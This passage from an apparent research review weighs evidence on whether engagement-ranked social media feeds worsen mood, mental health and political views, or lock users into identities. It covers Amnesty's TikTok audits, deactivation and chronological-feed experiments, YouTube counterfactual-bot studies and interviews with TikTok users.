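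Amnesty accepts that its test doesn't fully represent real teenagers, who rarely watch every sad video twice and skip all the rest. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the analysis, emphasised to Northeastern University that the accounts "just watched" the videos and never liked, shared or subscribed to anything.

Amnesty then used 12 automated accounts to measure how recommendations changed with what an account watched. Most of them replayed part of the viewing history of one of the original accounts, second for second, and then collected about 200 new recommendations without reacting to them. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the history, almost 13 per cent of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6 per cent, 16 per cent of the new recommendations were sad. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm, though it also grew with the amount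 watched.

Amnesty describes this as TikTok multiplying the share of sad content, but the comparison counts videos rather than viewing time. If an account is shown 100 videos of 20 seconds each, watches five sad ones twice and skips the others after 2 seconds, the sad videos make up 5 per cent of its history but more than half of its viewing time. Recommending 13 per cent sad videos after that would be a cautious response to a very strong signal. The real account also rewatched other videos about mental health, so the sad ones took up a smaller share of its time than in this example, but still far more than 4.9 per cent.

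The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the test. Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4 per cent of the recommendations in Amnesty's automated test, far below the level in its manual one. Amnesty thinks this is partly because some of the original videos had disappeared, and because a real phone may send TikTok more information. The effect is in the same direction in every test. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* adds that four of five new Instagram Teen Accounts received content about body image or disordered eating in 2025 despite their default protections. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the users' behaviour influenced what they received.

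### Does low mood lead people to negative material?

Test accounts show how a feed responds to lingering, but not whether unhappy people linger more. Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested a closely related question on the open web in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*. In two studies, 734 people browsed as they liked and then handed over their history, and software scored how negative the text of each page was. Those who read more negative pages reported worse mental health, but the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.14). People who were in a worse mood before browsing also chose somewhat more negative pages.

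In a third study, Kelly and Sharot tested cause and effect by randomly assigning 102 people to read two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages clearly lowered people's mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the group that had read the negative pages chose pages that scored about 30 per cent higher for negativity.

The pages lowered participants' mood, and the same participants then chose more negative pages. The first result is firmer. Kelly and Sharot attribute the second to mood, but some participants may have wanted to know more about what they had just read. An experiment that lowered mood another way, such as with sad music, would separate these explanations.

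The experiment involved no feed, and the data mostly left out social media. If people in a low mood pick more negative material by themselves, some of the gap that the TikTok and Instagram studies found would exist without any ranking. A feed could widen the gap, because the person no longer has to look for the next negative item. Kelly and Sharot suggest this too, but didn't test it. Longer studies are needed to find out whether the cycle leaves people more anxious over months.

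Kelly and Sharot's last experiments suggest that people may not want all of the negative material they choose. When labels beside Google results showed whether a page tended to make readers feel better or worse, 55 people chose negative pages less often than 54 people who saw no labels. Another 200 people, who all saw labels, chose positive pages 48 per cent of the time and negative pages 24 per cent. An autoplaying video gives the viewer no such warning. Kelly and Sharot don't recommend avoiding everything unpleasant, since a page on smoking and cancer may save a reader's life.

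### Company replies and what users get from these videos

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the Instagram study showed that the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer. 段智恆, summarising the Reuters story for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, adds that Meta had promised to bring what teenagers see into line with PG-13 film standards. The posts in the study did not break Instagram's rules, although Meta's own advisers had recommended limiting much of what these teenagers saw.

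TikTok has told European regulators that it tries to prevent concentrations of videos about subjects such as sadness, loneliness and weight loss, but Amnesty International saw no sign of this in its manual test. In March 2025, Amnesty asked TikTok what had changed since Amnesty's first report, and TikTok listed well-being measures. Most of these already existed at the time of that report, according to Amnesty's *TikTok fails to address risks to children and young people’s mental health*. TikTok did not respond to the 2025 findings before they were published. In November 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed over rabbit holes.

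A better defence of these feeds is that people in distress also find help and company in them. Maëlle, 18, told Amnesty that self-harm videos had "kept my head underwater", but she also said they made her feel less alone. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with people with eating disorders, who complained of a barrage of diet advertisements. Many of them also used the same platforms for practical advice on recovery.

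*The Tone of Awareness* (Ferraz de Arruda, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) found some of this support in 28,341 TikTok videos about mental health and 80,130 comments on them. Videos on painful subjects were often negative, while the comments tended to be more mixed or positive, especially on suicide prevention. The comments also included more extreme abuse than the videos did. Maëlle remembered the comments she had read as darker than the videos, with some people encouraging others to end their lives.

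Removing everything sad from a vulnerable person's feed would therefore remove some content that helps. Viewing time is a poor guide to which content helps, and likes are not much better. Maëlle used to like videos by people who harmed themselves, to give them strength, but later realised that they might have taken the likes as encouragement to continue.

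## Do engagement-ranked feeds make people more anxious or unhappy?

People arguing over this question cite three kinds of study. The first measures the overall effect of using social media, which includes the effects of private messages, lost sleep and time away from friends as well as the feed. The second compares ways of ranking a feed. The third measures how people react to particular content, such as the dieting and self-harm videos that some users receive in large numbers. The answers can differ. If classmates bully a girl in a group chat, for example, social media has harmed her, but ranking her feed differently would not have helped.

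Content can change how people feel for a short time, as Kelly and Sharot found with negative web pages and Milli and colleagues found with tweets. But a bad mood may pass within the hour. To find out whether such moods add up to lasting unhappiness, researchers have to change what people use, keep that change in place for weeks, and then ask how they feel.

### Quitting Facebook or Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report the largest experiment of this kind. Before the 2020 American presidential election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards,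 participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Meta's staff worked on the study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

People who stayed off for the full six weeks felt slightly better, by 0.060 standard deviations on the index for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. For comparison, the standard deviation of men's heights is about 7 centimetres, so 0.06 standard deviations is about 4 millimetres of height.

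| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness alone | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression alone | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety alone | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Where a person from the exact middle would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Share of the effect of an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |

(The paper gives the two percentages in the last row the wrong way round.) Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the change is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The effect on anxiety was the smallest of the three on both platforms and not statistically significant on either. The effect on the Instagram index was also no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

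Phone records from about a quarter of the participants show that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. Someone who moves from Instagram to TikTok has exchanged one engagement-ranked feed for another, so the experiment could understate the effect of feeds in general. It could also overstate the benefit of quitting, because participants knew they had quit, and anyone who has heard that social media is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone.

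Meta had already run a smaller test of its own. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the test, citing a filing by American school districts that are suing the company. According to the filing, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen worked on a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal. Firstpost reports that another asked whether keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. Meta has said publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's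 *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

The complaint about the media narrative presumably means that participants had read bad things about Facebook and expected to feel better without it. That is a weakness, but the election experiment, which Meta's researchers co-authored, has it too. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, count Project Mercury as evidence that quitting improves mental health. They give neither its sample size nor the size of its effects, so it adds little to the election experiment's estimate except agreement on the direction, and is better evidence of how Meta treated an unwelcome result.

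### Smaller trials and larger effects

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. As Haidt and Rausch summarise the results, restricting social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, and raised well-being by 0.22, several times the effects in the election experiment. But another review found that people felt neither better nor worse after giving up the platforms entirely, according to *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026).

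Researchers disagree partly because they group the trials differently. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers split the same data by duration and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156. Trial size probably matters too. Among the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues list, the average benefit was 0.11, and the largest, 0.47, came from a trial of only 140 people. A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals tend to prefer significant results. For adults, about 0.05 is therefore a safer estimate than 0.2.

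Telling people to cut down on social media, without paying them to quit, seems to achieve very little. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026) describes three experiments with 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. After three weeks, participants asked to stay within a daily limit, usually 30 minutes, felt no better than those who carried on as usual, but only 10 per cent of them had kept to 30 minutes for even one week. A fourth experiment raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half the participants still exceeded it on all 21 days, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need*. These results suggest that advising time limits doesn't work, but too few people complied to show much about the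 effects of using less.

In a much broader trial now under way, *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with data collection running through 2026. *Nature* provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, which makes a null result much less likely to go unpublished.

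### Changing only the ranking

Someone who quits Facebook gives up everything on it, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. Facebook may even have harmed people before it had a news feed, and a ranking algorithm couldn't explain that harm. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where it became available.

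Three large experiments changed the ranking while people stayed on the platform. In 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Participants used the platforms less and their political attitudes did not detectably change, but these results can't show whether anyone felt better. The other two experiments measured well-being. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the For You feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 4,965 who finished, switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly affect subjective well-being. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months, and also found no effect on well-being.

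The null results may be correct, or nearly so. Much of what makes people unhappy has nothing to do with their phones. If giving up Facebook improves people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, changing the order of posts might well do less.

That last inference is unreliable, however, because quitting also removes a platform's benefits. Suppose that the ranking lowers people's well-being by 0.15 and contact with friends raises it by 0.09. Quitting would then raise well-being by 0.06, while switching to a harmless ranking would raise it by 0.15.

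The experiments could also have missed an effect of this size. In the X experiment, the margins of error for political attitudes were around 0.09 standard deviations either way among people who switched to the ranked feed. If the margin for well-being was similar, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, which depends on health, money and family, among other things, and may barely respond to seven weeks of different posts. Stray and colleagues' software worked only on desktop computers, so participants still got the ordinary feed on their phones. The designers of its rankings mainly wanted to reduce polarisation or spread reliable news, and none set out to make people happier.

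A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowered the well-being of one user in 20 by a full standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to below 84 per cent of it, and did not affect the other 19, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues looked for groups that were affected more than others and found that leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, though they had not planned that comparison in advance. People who started out unhappier did not benefit significantly more than others, which counts somewhat against the harm being concentrated among them. But the researchers only compared the unhappier half with the happier half, which is too coarse to pick out one person in 20.

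### One person quits and everyone else stays

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) gives further reasons why small effects in trials are compatible with large effects in society. Trials measure what happens when someone stops using social media for a few weeks, often after years of use. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after three weeks without Instagram. A longer break might help her more, or the benefit might fade as the novelty wears off.

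The trials also take one person off a platform while their friends remain. Haidt and Rausch describe a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on campus were giving up the app too, the students were willing to pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A person who quits alone may miss invitations and may still hear from friends about what is on the app. Experiments on ranking have a similar problem, because engagement ranking also affects what appears in chronological feeds.

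Felton's argument removes an objection to the claim that social media has greatly harmed teenagers, but it isn't evidence for the claim, and Felton doesn't present it as such. A better test is to change social media use across a whole social circle at once. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes a trial in Bradford, England, that will give half of the participating school year groups a daily limit and a night-time curfew. The participants are 12 to 15 years old, and the registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome.

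### The dispute over teenagers

The Bradford trial will also fill a gap in the evidence on age. A 2026 review, *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, found that experiments on restricting social media had left out the young people whom governments now want to ban. None included anyone under 16, according to Courthouse News' *Teen social media bans spread despite limited evidence*, and in about 40 per cent of them restriction did not help adults or made them feel worse. Some of the review's authors have declared ties to social media companies, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*.

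Without experiments, the dispute is mostly about surveys. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that the harm is severe. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. They argue that studies reporting no link often combine measures that should be separate. In one review of 226 studies, the correlation between social media use and a broad measure of well-being was practically zero, but it was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. At those levels, differences in use are associated with about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in symptoms. That association is small on average, but similar data may show a doubled risk among the heaviest users.

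Neither description shows which came first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and one of Haidt's main critics, suggests that struggling teenagers turn to their phones much as struggling adults do, according to Persuasion's *Teen social media bans miss the point*. Studies that follow teenagers over time should help, but their results conflict. Haidt and Rausch cite several in which heavier use predicted later depression. But Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* reports on a large British study in which increases in use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later for girls or boys. A study that checks after a year would miss an effect that builds up and fades within a few weeks.

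There is also reason to distrust correlational studies, whether they find no harm or a lot. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, including methods that follow the same people over time, and compared the results with those of their experiment. The errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

Haidt and Rausch add evidence from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, where mental health worsened, especially among young women, after fast internet connections spread. This evidence avoids the problem that unhappy people may choose to use social media more, but fast connections also brought games, films and pornography, which could have contributed to the decline. Haidt and Rausch think social media was probably a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s, but accept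 that their evidence doesn't prove it. Their essay appears in the World Happiness Report (2026), where another chapter finds that links between social media and life satisfaction are stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not by enough to explain the large falls in life satisfaction there. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with a strong sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gain associated with low social media use.

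Even a small average effect can matter, because it moves some people across a threshold. On one common questionnaire, scores average 51 with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. Haidt and Rausch calculate that an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would cut the number of people scoring below 41 by about a third. By the same calculation, the improvement of 0.06 standard deviations in the Facebook experiment would cut it by about 11 per cent. Both calculations assume that everyone improves equally and that results from adults apply to teenagers.

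The two sides also disagree about the consequences of being wrong. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to go by the balance of probabilities, because making children wait until 16 for an account would do them little harm. Odgers thinks it would do them considerable harm, since adults have already driven teenagers out of public spaces and would now be closing the places where they meet online. The surveys suggest that moderate use is not the problem. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) report in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* that, among more than 270,000 15- and 16-year-olds in 47 countries, girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives. Brown (2026), in *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens?*, describes a study in which moderate users fared better than both heavy users and abstainers. However, the abstainers may have been lonelier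 to begin with.

Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, has not yet provided a test. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s in its sample were still using the restricted platforms three months after the ban took effect.

Very heavy use is a reasonable warning sign for depression, particularly in girls, and is probably part of the cause for some of them. How much of that comes from the feed is unknown, because surveys that count hours don't separate time spent messaging friends from time spent watching recommended videos.

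### What "addiction" means

Haidt and Rausch put the rate of "addiction and problematic use" at around 10 per cent, which would be almost four million American adolescents. They add that Facebook itself found that compulsive use affected the sleep, work, parenting or relationships of 12.5 per cent of its users.

Psychiatrists use the word addiction more narrowly. The closest recognised condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization added to its classification of diseases in 2019. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair their life, normally for at least 12 months. The American Psychiatric Association's manual includes gambling disorder as the only addiction that doesn't involve a drug, and lists internet gaming as a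 subject for further study. Neither manual includes addiction to social media. If the standard for gaming disorder were applied to social media, someone who scrolls for three hours every night and regrets it would not meet it, but a student who has failed a year because they could not stop scrolling might.

When Meta surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, 85 per cent agreed that social media can be addictive. Haidt and Rausch interpret people's worse mood during breaks of a few days from social media as a kind of withdrawal, though people cut off from their friends' news might feel worse without being addicted. Ferguson (2026) argues in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* that researchers have reached no consensus that social media is addictive.

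Attempts to cut down or quit give mixed evidence of addiction. Hardly any of the young iPhone users kept to 30 minutes a day, which looks like a loss of control, but the researchers chose the limit and many participants may not have cared about it. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram, and only 15 to 20 per cent of them used the platform on a typical day over the next five weeks. These participants had agreed to the price beforehand, so people who felt unable to quit had probably stayed out of the study. Payments also help some people stop taking drugs, so quitting for $150 doesn't prove that someone was never addicted.

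## Do feeds lock people into narrow interests and identities?

A feed could change how people see themselves without questions about happiness detecting it. Suppose a woman forgets an appointment and that evening lingers on a TikTok video about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). TikTok shows her more such videos. Over the next month she starts to think of her lateness and untidy desk as symptoms, searches for the term, and tells friends she has ADHD. TikTok responds to her searches and longer viewing by showing her still more of these videos. This is an identity loop, in which the system infers a category from someone's behaviour and shows them content for it, and the person comes to act and describe themselves in ways that fit the category.

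The system may have detected only that she watches the same videos as certain other people. It can do this without a category called ADHD, in which case the label comes from the people who made the videos.

In a filter bubble, personalisation shows a person mainly what fits their existing views or tastes. A jazz lover whose feed contains only jazz is in a filter bubble, but she isn't in an identity loop if she would have called herself a jazz lover anyway. An identity loop can start from a wrong guess about the person, and it requires the person to change. It is therefore harder to demonstrate than a filter bubble, because researchers have to measure the person as well as the feed. The largest studies have done this for politics.

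### Switching X's feed on and off

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, but it did find political effects. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used X's default For You feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers paid everyone to use a randomly assigned feed, so some people switched in each direction and others kept the feed they already used.

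| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to For You | Stayed on For You | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Not positive about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the For You feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. That shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

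Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A small sample can't explain this, since three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the other. The feed changed some opinions in seven weeks, but neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own political side than towards the other (affective polarisation).

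The algorithm also showed Democrats more from the other side, whereas a filter bubble would have shown them less. Conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political posts in their chronological feeds and 9.3 per cent in their For You feeds. If these Democrats were in a bubble, it came mostly from the accounts they followed, although the For You feed had probably introduced them to some of them. However, the algorithm did favour political activists from the user's own side.

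Activists of all kinds wrote 27.3 per cent of posts in X's For You feed, compared with 21.5 per cent in its chronological feed. News organisations wrote 11.3 per cent of For You posts, compared with 26.7 per cent of chronological posts. The average For You post had nearly five times as many likes as the average chronological post. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate choice by X to promote conservative posts.

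### Why the effect lasted

Gauthier and colleagues think that opinions persisted because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Participants who switched to the For You feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers estimate that if these participants switched back, posts by conservative accounts would make up about 24 per cent of their chronological feeds, compared with 15 per cent for people who had never switched. That estimate relies on a browser extension that only 599 participants ran at the end of the study.

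University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents these follows as the explanation for the lasting effect. The researchers claim only that the follows help explain it, and they are right to be cautious. Only about a tenth of the people who had been using the For You feed all along followed any conservative account, so the accounts can't explain why everyone else's opinions lasted. People may simply keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that prompted it.

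The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. A further experiment could test the role of followed accounts by switching the algorithm off for two groups and, in one group, also removing the accounts that people had found through the algorithm.

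### The null result at Meta

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2020 Meta experiment described earlier, in which a chronological feed did not detectably change people's political attitudes. The feed did show them more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

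Both results can be true, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Suppose Facebook's ranking introduced a man to a page about immigration in 2016, and by 2020 its posts had changed his mind. If researchers then gave him a chronological feed, he would still see the page's posts and probably keep his new opinion. Comparing him with a similar man who kept the ranked feed would show no difference, even if the ranking had changed both men's minds.

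This could also explain why polarisation fell in a 2018 experiment in which people quit Facebook, since quitting cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranking. But it is only a possible explanation of Meta's null result. No comparable experiment has switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who were not already used to it, and ranking there may never have had much influence on opinions. Facebook's and Instagram's ranked feeds also contained less politics than their chronological feeds, while X's contained more. The two experiments partly agree, since neither changed affective polarisation.

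Another part of the Meta project came closer to testing the filter bubble by reducing how much content people saw from like-minded sources. This did not change their political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess. These participants, too, had used Facebook's ranked feed for years. Like-minded sources supply a large part of what people see on Facebook, but personalisation accounts for less than half of that content.

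### What YouTube recommends and what people choose

YouTube has the worst reputation for narrowing people's views. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that its recommendations become more and more extreme, leading from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging videos to ultramarathon videos. Researchers who study politics call this a rabbit hole. They use the term only for recommendations that become more extreme over time, which is a stricter definition than Amnesty International's. Recommendations that keep showing the same side, even if they don't become more extreme, are enough for a filter bubble.

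Several audits have found that automated accounts that follow YouTube's recommendations receive politically slanted videos. These audits do not compare the recommendations with what the same viewer would have watched otherwise. If 20 out of 60 recommended videos are highly partisan, the recommender appears to increase partisan viewing, but the viewer might have chosen 35 such videos without it.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared the videos people chose on YouTube with those they would have seen by following its recommendations. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real people, about three quarters of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same evidence about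 all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and a smaller test with far-left viewers had similar results. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the sessions went on.

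In another test, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then watched videos from the history of a viewer with moderate tastes. Within about 30 of these, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right material. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the accounts had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar did not.

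These results are strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations do not push most people towards extremes. But they apply to the system as it was in early 2023, four years after YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content, and nobody can rerun the test on the old version. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

A larger difficulty is that this method treats whatever the real person chose next as that person's own preference. Someone who looks for far-right videos in 2022 may have acquired the taste from recommendations in 2017. The accounts can show what the recommender adds now, but not what it contributed to the person's tastes. The test of switching to moderate videos has a similar limit. It shows that the sidebar changes quickly for a viewer who has lost interest, which doesn't describe a person in an identity loop.

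In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people. They built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. The balanced system offered two videos from each side, while the slanted system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

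People's choices shifted with the recommendations. When these were slanted, the share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points. Attitudes hardly changed. Only two effects on policy views were statistically significant. Both were in one study of the minimum wage, where conservatives, and moderates who started with a conservative video, became slightly more conservative. The larger effect was equivalent to a fifth of the group moving one step on every five-point question.

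The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which series people watched made no difference to their views. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's real recommendations and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over years, or one confined to a few susceptible people. In the simulations described earlier, users' tastes narrowed only after thousands of recommendations. The slanted system was also fairly mild, since one video in four always came from the other side. But the experiments were sensitive enough to detect that moderates' views depended slightly on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer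 experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their views.

Slanted recommendations sometimes affected viewing time. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that their moderates leaned somewhat liberal and so disliked being offered one conservative video after another. A system that maximises viewing time would therefore learn to slant recommendations towards the side a viewer prefers, whether or not this changes anyone's opinions.

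A recommender might also learn to drop politics. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a study in which YouTube's short-video feed tended to move viewers of political videos towards ordinary entertainment. X's For You feed likewise contained more entertainment than its chronological feed. So feeds may narrow many people's view of politics mainly by showing them less of it.

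### Recognising oneself on TikTok

Political experiments are a poor test of the identity loop, because most adults already identify with a political side. The loop is more plausible for a category that someone has just begun to consider, such as a diagnosis or a sexual orientation. The evidence here comes mostly from interviews with TikTok users. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You* that new users of other social networks begin by choosing friends or accounts to follow, whereas TikTok begins by making inferences from signals such as viewing time.

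Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2023), in *I See Me Here*, interviewed 16 people aged 17 to 53 who watched TikTok videos about mental health. One participant explained how videos about ADHD and autism came to fill part of their feed. The participant usually didn't like the videos, but watched them to the end, sometimes more than once, to understand them. The system could not distinguish viewers who were curious about a condition from viewers who had it.

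Two participants credited TikTok with their ADHD diagnoses. One recognised their own behaviour in the videos and took them to a psychiatrist, who had noticed the same things and referred the participant for tests, which confirmed ADHD. In cases like this, the loop led someone to an accurate description of themselves and to treatment they might otherwise have missed.

Another participant worried about a friend with a family history of bipolar disorder, who assumed she had it too after seeing lists of symptoms on TikTok. The participant distinguished watching something casually from absorbing it completely, to the point where "I'm becoming what I consume." This describes an identity loop well, but it is one person's account of someone else, and the friend may have had the disorder.

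Many videos describe symptoms so broadly that almost anyone could recognise themselves. One viral video presented stepping on crunchy leaves as a sign of ADHD, and Milton and colleagues cite early research suggesting that half of the ADHD content on TikTok was misleading. Recognising yourself in such a video is weak evidence that you have the disorder. Suppose that 5 per cent of viewers have ADHD, and that a video about losing track of time seems familiar to 90 per cent of them and to 40 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 viewers, 45 with ADHD and 380 without it will recognise themselves, so only about one in nine of the people who find the video familiar has ADHD. If all 425 watch to the end, a feed that ranks by viewing time will send them more ADHD videos, and many will believe the app has detected that they have the disorder.

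Some people also credit their feed with revealing their sexuality to them, in personal essays with titles such as "TikTok Thinks I'm Gay". Heggestad discusses these essays in *Coming Out through Algorithms* and objects that they give the technology too much credit and neglect everything else involved. Someone who lingers on videos by gay couples may already have been wondering about their sexuality, and the feed may have given them only the occasion to say so.

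The interviews and essays show how people experience the loop, but not how often it occurs or whether the feed causes it. Milton and colleagues recruited only people who already engaged with mental health videos, which excluded anyone who saw a few and swiped on. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that randomly gave some users more videos about a condition they had never considered, then asked them months later how they would describe themselves. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically for a mental illness, but might be acceptable for a harmless category such as "night owl" or "introvert".

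Some participants also felt unable to leave a category, and Milton and colleagues compare the feed to a runaway train. One participant had looked for videos by trauma survivors in 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion, and found them helpful for a time. The feed then kept showing videos about trauma, many unrelated to the participant's experience, and the participant had to steer it back by liking videos on older interests. Several participants said that pressing "not interested" didn't seem to work.

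This seems to conflict with the tests by Jamie and colleagues, in which software that skipped mental health videos soon received fewer of them. But few people can skip an upsetting subject as consistently as software can, and someone trying to avoid it would probably notice every video that remained.

People don't always accept the categories a feed puts them in. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users, who described changing their behaviour in the app so that the feed's picture of them would match how they saw themselves. They also believed that the algorithm suppressed videos related to some identities, including ones based on race, body size, disability and class, though the interviews can't show whether it did.

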